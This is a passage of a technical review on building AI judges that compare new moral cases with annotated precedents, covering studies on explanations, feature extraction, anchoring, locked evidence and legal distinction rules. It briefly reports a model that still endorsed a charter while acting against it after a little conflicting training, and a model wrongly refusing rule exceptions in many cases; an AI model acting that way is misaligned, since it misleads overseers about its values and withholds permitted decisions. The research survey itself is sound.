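Surprisingly, explanations written by people lowered the average for three of the five models. He, Wu and colleagues trace this to what the models wrote about the new cases. After human-written examples, the models tended to repeat the sentences they were given. Given "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her", Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." After GPT-3.5's examples, it wrote that the second sentence contradicts the first, which leads directly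 to the answer.

The same difference matters for precedents. The annotation "A nurse asked for gentle wording of news about a patient" only repeats the facts of precedent A. The annotation "The news is true, which counts for writing the message" connects a feature to the verdict, so a judge can apply it to another case.

The problem with GPT-3.5's unguided explanations was their length. When He, Wu and colleagues asked for shorter ones, Mistral's average rose from 46.4% to 56.2% and Zephyr's from 58.1% to 62.3%. Three out of four human raters had preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to those written by people, yet none of the five models did better with the unguided explanations than with the human-written ones. Reviewers' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge's notes.

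He, Wu and colleagues also checked whether any additional text would have had the same effect by shuffling the explanations so that each example carried one written for another. GPT-3.5 then did much worse than with no explanations at all. The content of the notes matters, and a wrong note can be worse than none, which is another reason to review any notes that a model writes for old verdicts.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the examples closest in meaning to each new case instead of random ones. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.0% on ordinary sentence pairs but fell from 61.4% to 58.1% on adversarial ones. With randomly chosen examples that included explanations, accuracy was 75.5% on ordinary pairs and 69.8% on adversarial ones. A system that looks up the most similar precedents may therefore do well on routine cases but lead to more misleading comparisons on difficult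 ones.

### Annotation or reasoning?

As in the GPT-3 experiments, the models that saw explanations also wrote one for each new case. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, separated the two effects. They repeated the comparison on newer models and added a version in which GPT-4o saw bare examples followed by an instruction to think step by step. These are its average scores on the three parts of ANLI, the hardest dataset:

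| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare examples | 64.4% |
| Examples with an explanation of the correct label | 68.2% |
| Bare examples and an instruction to think step by step | 68.8% |
| Examples with an explanation for every possible label | 70.9% |

Ordinary explanations helped GPT-4o no more than reasoning about the new case did. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't clearly benefit from them, and scored lower with them on five of the eight adversarial tests. Much of the gain in the earlier studies may therefore have come from making the models reason. Current models often reason before answering, so explanations might help them even less.

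However, this finding may not carry over to precedents. GPT-4o already knows what it means for one sentence to follow from another, so it doesn't need examples to learn which feature counts. A judge reading bare precedents A and B may need that information. It can guess from general moral knowledge that truth matters more than the requester's job, but it can't reason its way to an unusual deciding feature if the verdicts are also consistent with others. The GPT-3 results fit this view, since explanations helped most when the model wouldn't have chosen the intended feature by itself.

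The best method in the table annotates each example with an argument for every possible label, followed by the correct label. A note on precedent A would therefore include the best argument against writing the message, perhaps that a doctor should deliver such news. For each of five models, this format beat both bare examples and ordinary explanations on at least six of the eight adversarial tests.

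GPT-4o scored only 68.5% when asked to explore the reasons for each label without being shown how, because it often produced general reasoning instead. Here the annotated examples helped by demonstrating how to weigh up a case. On ordinary data, however, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 83.7% with bare examples to 78.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on sentence pairs by 7 points.

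Two smaller results from 2026 are also mixed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of models that classify speakers from what they say, removed the detailed labelling rules and borderline cases from the prompt, leaving short definitions with one example. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did noticeably worse on five of nine labels. But three models did slightly better on the label "serious", perhaps because the rules had been too restrictive. On that label, a fourth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explained its answer by referring to the example instead of the new text in 76% of cases. The researchers attributed this to the prompt's formatting, and the other models didn't do it.

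Namazov and colleagues showed AI judges a legal expert's comments on sample extracts and asked them to assess other extracts as the expert would. For agreement on whether an extract was sufficient, kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, which is usually called fair. With only 30 documents, the uncertainty was too large to show that the comments had helped.

### Past choices with and without reasons

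*Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 predicted which of two cards GPT-4o would find funnier as the answer to a prompt. The experiment used only the 244 combinations on which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards, so Claude would be wrong whenever it predicted its own preference. Claude saw 97 of these combinations as examples and predicted GPT-4o's choice on the other 147.

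| What Claude was given | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A request for its own preference | 0.7% |
| An instruction to predict the judge's choice | 19.0% |
| The same, with GPT-4o named as the judge | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's 97 past choices | 72.8% |
| The same 97 choices with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

The reasons corrected 24 predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time. The gain was 9.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 17 points, calculated as in the nurse example. The choices alone raised accuracy much more, by 47 points. If the same holds for moral precedents, a developer with no precedents should collect verdicts first, and notes would then be a useful addition.

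This comparison isolates the effect of the reasons better than the earlier ones because the past choices were identical and only the reasons were added. The task also resembles an AI judge's work, since the right answer depends on what a particular evaluator values. But Claude had to overcome its own preference, which is a different problem from ignoring a surface feature that the precedents happen to share.

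Winter and Lakhany also didn't try shuffled reasons, so some of the gain could have come from having more of GPT-4o's writing to imitate. And the game had only 32 answer cards, so the same cards very likely appeared in both the examples and the test. A reason that praised one card for its absurdity could have helped Claude predict later choices involving that card without teaching it anything general about GPT-4o's taste. The researchers list transfer to dissimilar cases as a question for future work.

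### When training pulls the other way

GPT-3's persistent reliance on sentiment has a counterpart in newer models. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at answering from the opposite side when explicitly told to, even on topics not covered in training.

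In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested value. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the model's default preference mostly unchanged. The experiment used instructions rather than annotated cases, but it suggests that a judge trained firmly towards one set of values may misapply a note based on another. A developer could easily check whether the judge can interpret a note by asking which verdict the note supports.

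Developers can also train a model on precedents instead of putting them in its prompt. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied how written explanations affect this kind of learning. The models chose ships for trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. The researchers first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship.

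On conflict cases, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The documents determined which lesson the models drew from ambiguous examples, as a precedent annotation is supposed to. But when the researchers replaced only 164 of the first model's examples (2%) with ones in which profit overrode the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it.

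Baines and colleagues didn't test notes attached to individual cases, which might hold up better than separate documents. Still, a few precedents decided on grounds other than the stated ones could undo the effect of many good explanations. Anyone training a judge on annotated precedents should look for such cases first.

An annotation could also name the surface feature the judge should ignore. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried this with small models trained from scratch to classify images from examples. In one task, most water birds appeared against water and most land birds against land. Marking the background on each example made no difference when all the training came from that task, but similar marks helped when the training covered many tasks with different misleading features. Even then, the model failed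 completely when the researchers greatly strengthened the background signal. Language models have had far more varied training, so they may be better at using such marks.

### No test on moral judgments

No published experiment appears to compare annotated with bare precedents on moral judgments. Jin and colleagues' experiments with safety codes come close but don't isolate the effect of reasons. Winter and Lakhany suggest extending their method to moral judgment in future.

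Suitable material already exists. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) uses moral situations labelled with the moral foundation at stake (such as fairness), a rule of thumb that explains what is right or wrong, and a verdict. The first two labels could serve as notes. A researcher would still have to choose precedents in which the moral consideration coincides with a surface feature and write new cases in which the two conflict.

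Such an experiment should compare precedents with no notes, precedents with correct notes, precedents with shuffled notes, and a single instruction that states the deciding feature. It should test each version with and without a request to reason about the new case, because reasoning alone matched ordinary explanations for GPT-4o. Each of the eight resulting prompts would need about 300 conflict cases to detect an effect as small as the 6.9 points that explanations added for text-davinci-002's default features.

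## Making the judge list features before it decides

A judge that has to reason before answering can still settle on a verdict early and then look for features that support it. A structured comparison prompt therefore starts with extraction, in which the judge records the features of the new case without giving a verdict. For the nurse's request, a developer could do this in four steps:

1. The developer takes the two features named in the notes on precedents A and B, and asks about each in a separate call that shows only the new case. One call would read, "Does the person most affected agree to what the message conveys? Answer yes, no or not stated, and copy the words that show it. Do not say whether the request is acceptable."
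2. Another call covers anything missing from the list: "Name up to three other features that could affect whether the assistant may write this message. Copy the words that show each one. Do not give a verdict."
3. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the case, deletes any note that fails, and saves the rest.
4. The judge receives the saved notes and the annotated precedents, with the instruction, "Compare the cases using only these notes. Do not add to them or change them."

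A good judge would quote "is in pain" to show that the message is false, and "wants his family to know" to show that the patient doesn't agree to it. In step 2, the judge might add that a nurse is asking. These steps won't remove that detail, because it is true and easy to quote. The judge has to discard it later, when it sees that the note on A doesn't mention nurses.

| Choice | Mistake it should prevent |
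|---|---|
| Give the judge a list of features | Overlooking something that decided earlier cases |
| Add an open question | Ignoring something that no precedent raised |
| Ask about each feature separately | Letting one answer influence the next |
| Hide the precedents | Noticing only what fits a precedent's verdict |
| Require quotations | Making up facts |
| Save the notes before the comparison | Rewriting the facts to suit a verdict |

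Researchers have tested most of these choices, but separately and mostly on tasks other than moral judgment.

### Given lists and open questions

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) presented an early prompt of this kind in *When to Make Exceptions*. They asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, whether it was acceptable to break a rule in a particular case, such as jumping a queue to get sugar for a diabetic. The model first answered questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. They added each answer to the next prompt and asked for the verdict last. They called the method MoralCoT, for moral chain of thought.

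On 148 cases, the questions raised the model's agreement with the majority verdict only from 64.4% to 66.1%. Always answering "no" would have scored 60.8%. The questions mainly made the model allow exceptions more often. It wrongly refused them in roughly 23% of cases instead of 35%, but wrongly allowed them in about 11% instead of under 1%.

The gain was small partly because the model often got the intermediate questions wrong. When asked whether an action respected the purpose of the rule, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 37% for random guessing. Extraction can't help much if the extracted features are wrong, so a developer should check the judge's answers about features as well as its verdicts.

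Jin and colleagues also looked for signs that InstructGPT was responding to wording. Across all pairs of cases, similarity in wording correlated only weakly with similarity in verdicts (0.19), but among cases about queues for a bathroom the correlation was 0.90. This is only weak evidence that the model wrongly treated cases as alike because of their wording, since similar cases often deserve the same verdict and some of the subsets tested were small.

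Later work used better models. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions. Compared with asking for a verdict alone, asking the models to reason freely first raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, having them work through a standard list of ten human values together with an ethical theory centred on care for others raised it by 3.7, and telling them to derive the answer from first principles raised it by 7.3.

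The list of values therefore added almost nothing to free reasoning. Both gains may also be slightly inflated, because Chakraborty and colleagues chose the list as the best of 32 combinations of values and theories they had tried with two of the models on the same four datasets, and they chose the first-principles prompt in a similar way. However, a list of universal values is very different from a list of deciding features, because almost every moral case involves some of the ten values, whereas a feature such as "the person most affected agrees" separates A from B.

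Giving the judge a list of features also influences what it looks for, and so does the wording of an open question. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a four-step prompt: identify the main moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. The researchers left out words such as "duties" and "consequences" to avoid steering the model towards one ethical theory, and considered whether even "perspectives" might encourage it to weigh costs against benefits. They wanted neutral wording so that they could observe the model's own reasoning, but a developer who wants the judge to follow precedents has good reason to steer it towards the features that decided those cases.

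The open-ended question in step 2 resembles one in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which asks a model for up to five morally relevant features of a story. The model must also divide 100 points of importance among them and say what further information would matter. The limit of five is useful because models can otherwise produce very long lists, as Zhu and Lazar found. Asking what is missing is also useful, because if the case doesn't say what the patient wanted, the judge should record that gap instead of guessing. Asking for weights at this stage is riskier, because a judge that gives "the message is false" 90 points has nearly decided the case before seeing any precedent.

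### When the questions aren't enough

Legal doctrine is a well-developed version of the given list, since it tells a court which questions to answer and in what order. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether doctrine guides a model in the same way. They gave seven models short official summaries of 13 cases on freedom of assembly and asked whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation.

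With only the facts, the models were right 72.9% of the time. In a second version, they also received the court's four-stage test and the questions for each stage: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. Other versions added material from the court's own guide to its case law. The table shows the gain over the facts alone.

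| Added to the facts | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The four-stage test and its questions | 2.0 points |
| Passages from the guide that resemble the case | 7.3 points |
| A network linking legal tests, questions and past cases | 14.3 points |
| Passages and network, presented separately | 17.2 points |
| Passages and network, combined into an outline | 22.7 points |

The questions alone made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. They also didn't improve the quality of the reasoning, which was rated mostly by other models. The test is well known, so the models probably knew the questions already and lacked the material to answer them. In the nurse case, the answers are in the case itself, so a list of questions might help more if it includes some the judge would not have thought of.

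GPT-5 prepared the outline by listing the questions the case raised, attaching passages from the guide to each one, and then marking each point as critical, important or routine. The outline contained no verdict, and it came with instructions for the deciding model to make every legal assessment itself. This method resembles the extraction sequence above, and it did better than giving the model the same two kinds of material to combine. But marking a point as critical can hint at an answer, so the outline may not have been completely neutral.

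The size of these gains is very uncertain. With 13 cases, the 95% interval for the outline's gain runs from about 10 to 35 points. Engel and colleagues point out that the newer models' training data may include the decisions. The training data of two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could not include them, and both models went from several errors to getting all 13 cases right when given passages from the guide. But the guide was a 2025 edition and may have discussed some of the 13 judgments. GPT-5, which wrote the outlines for every model, may also have been trained on some of the results.

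The researchers wanted to find out whether doctrine could keep a model from deciding on ideological grounds or falling for a party's manipulation. They measured the models' agreement with the court and didn't give them slanted facts or manipulative arguments. The experiment therefore shows that doctrinal material guides a model towards the expected answer, but not that it protects the model from pressure towards a different one.

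### Hiding the precedents during extraction

If the judge reads "Precedent A, acceptable" before it describes the new case, it may pay more attention to what the two have in common. Earlier verdicts can influence a judge even when they are arbitrary. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), judges scored answers from 0 to 5. One group saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. A second group was also told that the answer was a revision. A third group was told this too, and was given a random number below the pass mark, presented as the score from an earlier evaluation. The study concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the new evaluation.

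The third group's prompt also included the attempt number and had a different layout, so the effect isn't due to the score alone. The earlier score was also for the same answer, whereas a precedent's verdict is for another case. A judge has good reason to consider precedents at some point, so their verdicts only need to stay hidden until the judge has saved its notes.

If the precedents are hidden entirely, the judge can't look for features it hasn't been given. The sequence above avoids this by giving the judge the feature names from the annotations without the cases or their verdicts. The judge's notes on the new case then also use the same vocabulary as the precedents.

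### Locking the evidence before scoring

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether quoted and saved notes protect a judge from irrelevant features. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or declared a tie. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so they differed little in quality. The researchers then added cues that shouldn't matter, such as labels naming each summary's source, redundant text, or more confident wording.

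They compared three methods:

- **Direct verdict.** The judge chooses and briefly explains why.
- **Criteria.** The judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then chooses.
- **Locked evidence.** The judge writes notes on the same four criteria, quoting the document or the summaries, and gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, and the totals decide the verdict.

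To measure the effect of a cue, Tapwal and colleagues compared the verdicts with and without it. Let *L* be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the cue favours, *O* the increase for the other summary, and *T* the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero. The label-directed share of movement is

*L* ÷ (*L* + *O* + *T*)

For example, without labels, Gemma-2-9B using criteria chose the first summary in 97 of 1,000 pairs, chose the second in 63 and declared 840 ties. When the first summary was labelled as written by a language model and the second as written by an older program, the counts were 680, 105 and 215. *L* is therefore 58.3 points, *O* is 4.2 and *T* is 0, so the share is 58.3 ÷ 62.5, or 0.93.

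The next table shows the range across the five judges when one summary contained redundant text or more confident wording. The absolute shift is *L*.

| Method | Padded text: share | Padded text: absolute shift | Confident wording: share | Confident wording: absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 points | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 points |
| Criteria | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 points | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 points |
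| Locked evidence | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 points | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 points |

Judges using criteria were more easily swayed than those giving a direct verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency leads judges to over-reward an assertive tone. Judges may likewise mistake padding for completeness. If so, developers should avoid listing features that judges can easily confuse with surface qualities such as tone or length. In the nurse case, "the message shows compassion" would be a bad choice, because a gentle lie can seem compassionate.

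The difference between the two methods looks much smaller in absolute shifts than in shares. Padding moved at most 14 verdicts in 100 towards the padded summary, and the ranges for direct verdicts and criteria overlap. Ties also affect the share differently for each method. Direct judges never declared a tie when there were no cues, so all their movement that didn't favour the padded summary must have gone into ties, which lowers the share. Judges using criteria already declared ties in 71% to 84% of pairs, which left less room for additional ties.

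The share is also unreliable when few verdicts change. With locked evidence and accurate labels, Gemma's share was about 0.42, even though *L* was only half a point.

Labels had much larger effects than style. Accurate labels moved verdicts towards the favoured summary by 29 to 51 points for direct judges, 55 to 71 for judges using criteria, and at most 1 point with locked evidence. But with the labels swapped, Gemma using criteria still preferred the first summary by 683 to 107, almost exactly as before. If it had been following the labels, its preference should have reversed. Adding labels changed the verdicts, but these counts don't show that the judges were responding to what the labels said.

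In another test, the judges decided with swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. Direct judges and judges using criteria changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked evidence. Locking the evidence reduced these changes even though the judges could see the labels while writing their notes.

### What the locking result leaves open

Some of the improvement probably comes from judges declaring more ties. Without cues, judges with locked evidence declared ties in 82% to 94% of pairs. That was mostly correct, because when two people compared 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92. But on such pairs, a judge that always answers "tie" would look perfectly resistant to every cue.

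Ties don't fully explain the result, since judges using criteria also declared many ties when there were no cues, but abandoned most of them once labels appeared. Judges with locked evidence kept their ties, and their few other verdicts stayed balanced. With accurate labels, Gemma chose the first summary 39 times and the second 36 times. Locking still needs to be tested on cases where one summary is clearly better and the cue favours the worse one. The nurse's request is that kind of case, and the judge has to choose between acceptable and unacceptable, so it can't avoid the influence of a surface feature by declaring a tie.

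The experiment also changed several things at once. The locked method added quotations, notes before the verdict, numerical scores and a fixed way of combining them. Whole-number scores produce many equal totals, so the scoring alone could account for some of the ties. The printed prompt for the criteria method has the judge give its verdict before its explanation. Those judges may not have worked through the criteria before choosing, so their poor results are weak evidence against listing features first.

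Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary. They studied only summaries, and their judges were far weaker than current models. Locking takes little effort and prevents a judge from revising its notes, so it is worth trying, but its effect on moral cases is unknown.

A developer can keep the judge's questions fixed, as well as its answers. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes an essay-marking system that turns a general scoring guide into a checklist and specifies what kind of evidence each item requires. The system then uses the same checklist for every essay in a run. Using one checklist for all precedents would stop the judge from checking for consent in one case but not in the next.

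Neither kind of lock guarantees that the notes determine the verdict. The judge could save accurate notes and then ignore them, and a developer can discover this only by changing a feature and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Explaining before or after the verdict

Results from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* seem to contradict the advice to write notes first. In that study, judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. They explained their verdict before giving it, explained it afterward, or gave no explanation. The researchers then trained small models on the verdicts and compared the results.

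Giving the verdict first produced the best trained model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. It did so in all eight comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter judge, but in only four of eight with a 20-billion-parameter judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a bad explanation and then base its verdict on it. If so, the advantage should shrink further with stronger judges, and might disappear in models that reason before they write anything visible.

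Verdict-first judges were also the most accurate in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. But they accepted more answers than judges that explained first. They recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but missed more of the ones it failed. For a judge deciding whether to allow a deceptive message, missing a failed criterion is a more serious error than overlooking one that was met.

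Explanations written after the verdict also matched it more often, in seven of eight settings. This is unsurprising, since the judge had already given the verdict it was explaining, and a match doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

Each of these explanations argued about whether an answer met a criterion, which is close to giving a verdict. In the nurse sequence, the judge instead extracts features by answering factual questions with quotations that a program can check, and it doesn't argue for either side. That should make it harder for one bad sentence to decide the case. A developer with a small judge should still compare extraction with a direct verdict before adopting it, because writing more can make such a judge worse.

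### One feature at a time

The same study compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all of them at once. Judging them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. The larger judge changed much less.

Combining the criteria also weakened the training signal, which depends on differences in reward within each group of responses. For one of the trained models, the small judge gave every response in a group the same reward in 2.6% of groups when it considered the criteria separately and in 33.8% when it considered them together. With the larger judge, the share rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%. Separate calls usually produced the better model, but judging the criteria together did so in six of 16 comparisons.

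In the nurse case, a judge that has just written that the message is false might assume that the patient objects to it. Asking about each feature in a separate call makes this less likely, because the judge answers the question about agreement without seeing its answer about truth. It also removes the effect of a feature's position on the list, because the judge sees only one question at a time.

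The main drawback is the number of calls. A list of 20 features would require 20 calls for each new case, and a judge that supplies rewards during training may decide many thousands of cases. The results above suggest that a strong judge can answer several questions in one call with little loss. A developer could check this on a sample by asking the questions separately and together, then counting how many answers change.

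## Comparing a new case with a precedent feature by feature

Once the judge has saved its notes on the new case, it can compare them with the notes on each precedent. Researchers in AI and law have written rules that a program can use to make this comparison.

### The comparison in four steps

1. List the features that appear in both cases.
2. List the features that appear only in the precedent.
3. List the features that appear only in the new case.
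4. Decide which of these differences weaken the precedent's support for the same verdict, and whether anything else makes up for them.

The lists contain only features that count for or against a verdict according to the precedents' notes. No note lists "a nurse is asking" as counting for or against a verdict, so that detail is not part of the comparison.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* gives an exact definition of a distinction for step 4. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the sets of features in the new case and the precedent, *o*₂ the precedent's verdict and, as before, *s*(*f*) the verdict that feature *f* favours. Then *f* is a distinction if either of these holds:

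- *f* ∈ *F*₂, *f* ∉ *F*₁ and *s*(*f*) = *o*₂. The precedent had a reason for its verdict that the new case lacks.
- *f* ∈ *F*₁, *f* ∉ *F*₂ and *s*(*f*) ≠ *o*₂. The new case has a reason against that verdict that the precedent lacked.

Under this definition, only half of the possible kinds of difference weaken the precedent:

| Where the feature appears | It favours the precedent's verdict | It favours the opposite verdict |
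|---|---|---|
| Both cases | Supports the same verdict again | Didn't prevent the verdict last time |
| Only the precedent | Distinction | Makes the new case clearer than the precedent |
| Only the new case | Makes the new case clearer than the precedent | Distinction |

Suppose that in A a relative objected to getting the news by message, and the message was acceptable anyway. A new case without that objection differs from A, but the argument for writing the message is even stronger. A judge told only to "list the differences" might treat the missing objection as a reason to reject A as a precedent.

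Here is the comparison for the nurse's false message:

| | With precedent A (acceptable) | With precedent B (unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| In both cases | nothing | message is false; no agreement |
| Only in the precedent | message is true; patient agrees | nothing |
| Only in the new case | message is false; no agreement | nothing |
| Distinctions | all four | none |

Nothing supports the analogy with A, because the new case lacks both reasons for A's verdict and adds two reasons against it. B matches the new case completely.

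The four distinctions from A describe only two differences, because "true" and "false" are opposite answers to one question. The standard list of factors for trade secret law contains similar pairs, such as "security measures" and "no security measures". If the judge counts distinctions, it should count each pair once.

The result also depends on the notes. If the annotator of A had wrongly listed the nurse's request as a reason for writing the message, the request would become a distinction from B, and the right precedent would look weaker than it is.

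### When a distinction is significant

Some distinctions don't matter because another fact serves the same purpose. If the company in a precedent kept its secrets in locked rooms and the company in the new case used nondisclosure agreements, a court might treat both as reasonable efforts to keep the information secret.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* uses a hierarchy from CATO, a system developed in the 1990s to teach legal argument. Factors are at the bottom, more general concerns such as "efforts to maintain secrecy" are in the middle, and legal issues are at the top. Each link upwards is strong or weak, and a path is weak if any link in it is weak. Weak support for a concern can be blocked by a factor in the same case that favours the other side and has a strong path to that concern. Unblocked support is called effective.

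A lawyer can *emphasise* a distinction if it effectively supports a concern that no factor on the same side effectively supports in the other case. An opponent can *downplay* it if the other case does have such a factor. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and an opponent can't downplay it.

The rule is simpler than it looks. For a distinction *D*, let *S* be the set of concerns and issues that it effectively supports, and let *R* be the set that factors on the same side effectively support in the other case. A lawyer can emphasise *D* if some member of *S* is missing from *R*, and an opponent can downplay it if some member of *S* is in *R*. *D* is therefore significant exactly when

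*S* ≠ ∅ and *S* ∩ *R* = ∅

One substitute at any level of the hierarchy is enough to make a distinction insignificant.

In the paper's example, a company sues a former employee for stealing trade secrets. The company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. In the precedent, another company without security measures lost. The employee's knowledge is a distinction between the cases, but the waiver isn't, because it favours the side that won the precedent. The employee's knowledge supports the concern that the employee had notice of confidentiality. Nothing in the precedent supported that concern for the company, so the distinction is significant and the company can argue that the precedent shouldn't apply.

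All four distinctions between the nurse's case and A are significant under any hierarchy that links each feature to some concern. The nurse's case has no feature in favour of writing the message, and A has none against it, so neither contains a substitute.

With a small change to the case, the hierarchy determines whether a distinction is significant, even though the feature table stays the same. Suppose the nurse wants to send true news, and the case doesn't state whether the patient agrees. The only distinction is that A's patient did agree. If the hierarchy links truth to honesty and agreement to privacy, nothing in the new case supports privacy, so the distinction is significant. If it links both to one concern, such as "treating the patient and his family fairly", the truth of the message makes up for the missing agreement, and the distinction is insignificant. If a developer added "Is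 the message acceptable?" as a single issue at the top, every feature could substitute for any other feature on the same side.

### How well models apply these rules

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested six models on three tasks, using 253 pairs of cases for each task. A program built every case from four factors and worked out the correct answers. The models received lists of factors instead of stories, so they could compare the cases without first having to extract the factors.

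In the first task, the models had to list all the distinctions. In the second, they also received the hierarchy and judged the role of one distinction. In the third, they had to list all the significant distinctions, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right.

| Model | All distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
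| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

In 2025, all six models could reliably find distinctions, which only requires comparing two short lists and checking which side each factor favours. To find the significant distinctions, a model has to trace every path from each one, check whether anything blocks it, and search the other case for substitutes.

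The strict scoring explains part of the drop on the third task. If Qwen3 with reasoning judged each of four distinctions correctly 78.7% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 38% of cases (0.787⁴), close to its actual 34%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 72%, far above its actual 23%. Even with eight distinctions, the maximum for two cases with four factors each, it gives 52%.

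The third task used different pairs of cases, which may have been harder. GPT-5 might also have handled each distinction less carefully when it had to process them all at once. The paper describes one such lapse by gpt-oss-120b, which classified "identical products" as a significant distinction because it found no substitute in the precedent. It missed that the defendant in the precedent used invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue through a different concern.

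Some of the errors may come from the rules. The prompt required models to look for a substitute in "the other case", but the paper's worked example uses the new case, which also contains the distinction. A model that adopted the second reading could reason consistently and still get many answers wrong.

Four of the five reasoning models wrote more before their wrong answers than before their right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (word fragments) when wrong and 3,081 when right. Harder cases probably require more reasoning and also lead to more errors, so this doesn't show that extra reasoning causes errors. Qwen3 scored far better with reasoning than without it. A developer could still use unusually long reasoning as a sign that a person should check the comparison.

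No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, and current models probably follow such rules much more reliably.

An ordinary program produced all the correct answers, so the comparison doesn't need a language model once the features and the hierarchy are in a form that a program can read. The AI judge can extract the features, and a few lines of code can find the distinctions and check for substitutes. If the judge has to do the comparison itself, asking it about one distinction at a time is safer than asking for a complete list.

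### Matching features that use different words

The program can only match features that have the same name. The landlord's letter about a repair and the nurse's message about a patient share almost no words, so they match only after someone has labelled both "false".

In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such descriptions help. Their system splits stories into events, pairs the most similar events, and picks the candidate story with the best overall match. In one test, each story came with one true parallel and one false one.

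When the true parallel had little surface resemblance to the original, the system chose it only 24% of the time using events extracted by Qwen3-8B, and 20% using those from Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would give 50%, so the original wording was misleading the system. When the models then described each event in general terms, turning "Johnny had too many projects" into "tasks workload", accuracy rose to 46% with both models. This removed most of the bias towards the false parallel, but accuracy was still slightly below that of guessing.

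The system judged similarity from numerical representations of short phrases, a much cruder method than having a current model read them. Khojasteh and colleagues also asked the models to do the whole comparison themselves. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 52% to 79% when the true parallel resembled the original on the surface, but lowered it from 52% to 42% when the parallel didn't. Llama's scores hardly changed. An instruction to compare cases carefully may therefore make a small model rely more on surface resemblance, unless the instruction also names the features to compare.

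The descriptions can also be too general. "Someone sends a message about another person's situation" fits the new case, A and B equally well. The names in the annotations are a good guide to how specific to be because they separated the precedents with different verdicts.

Even a model that has identified a common relation may fail to apply it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on puzzles such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …". When a model got a puzzle wrong, they replaced the first pair with one from a puzzle that used the same relation and that the model had solved. This changed the result in at most 38.4% of cases. In many of the others, the model seems to have had trouble applying the relation to the new item. A table reduces this risk because the judge answers the same question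 about each case separately and doesn't have to carry a relation over from one to the other.

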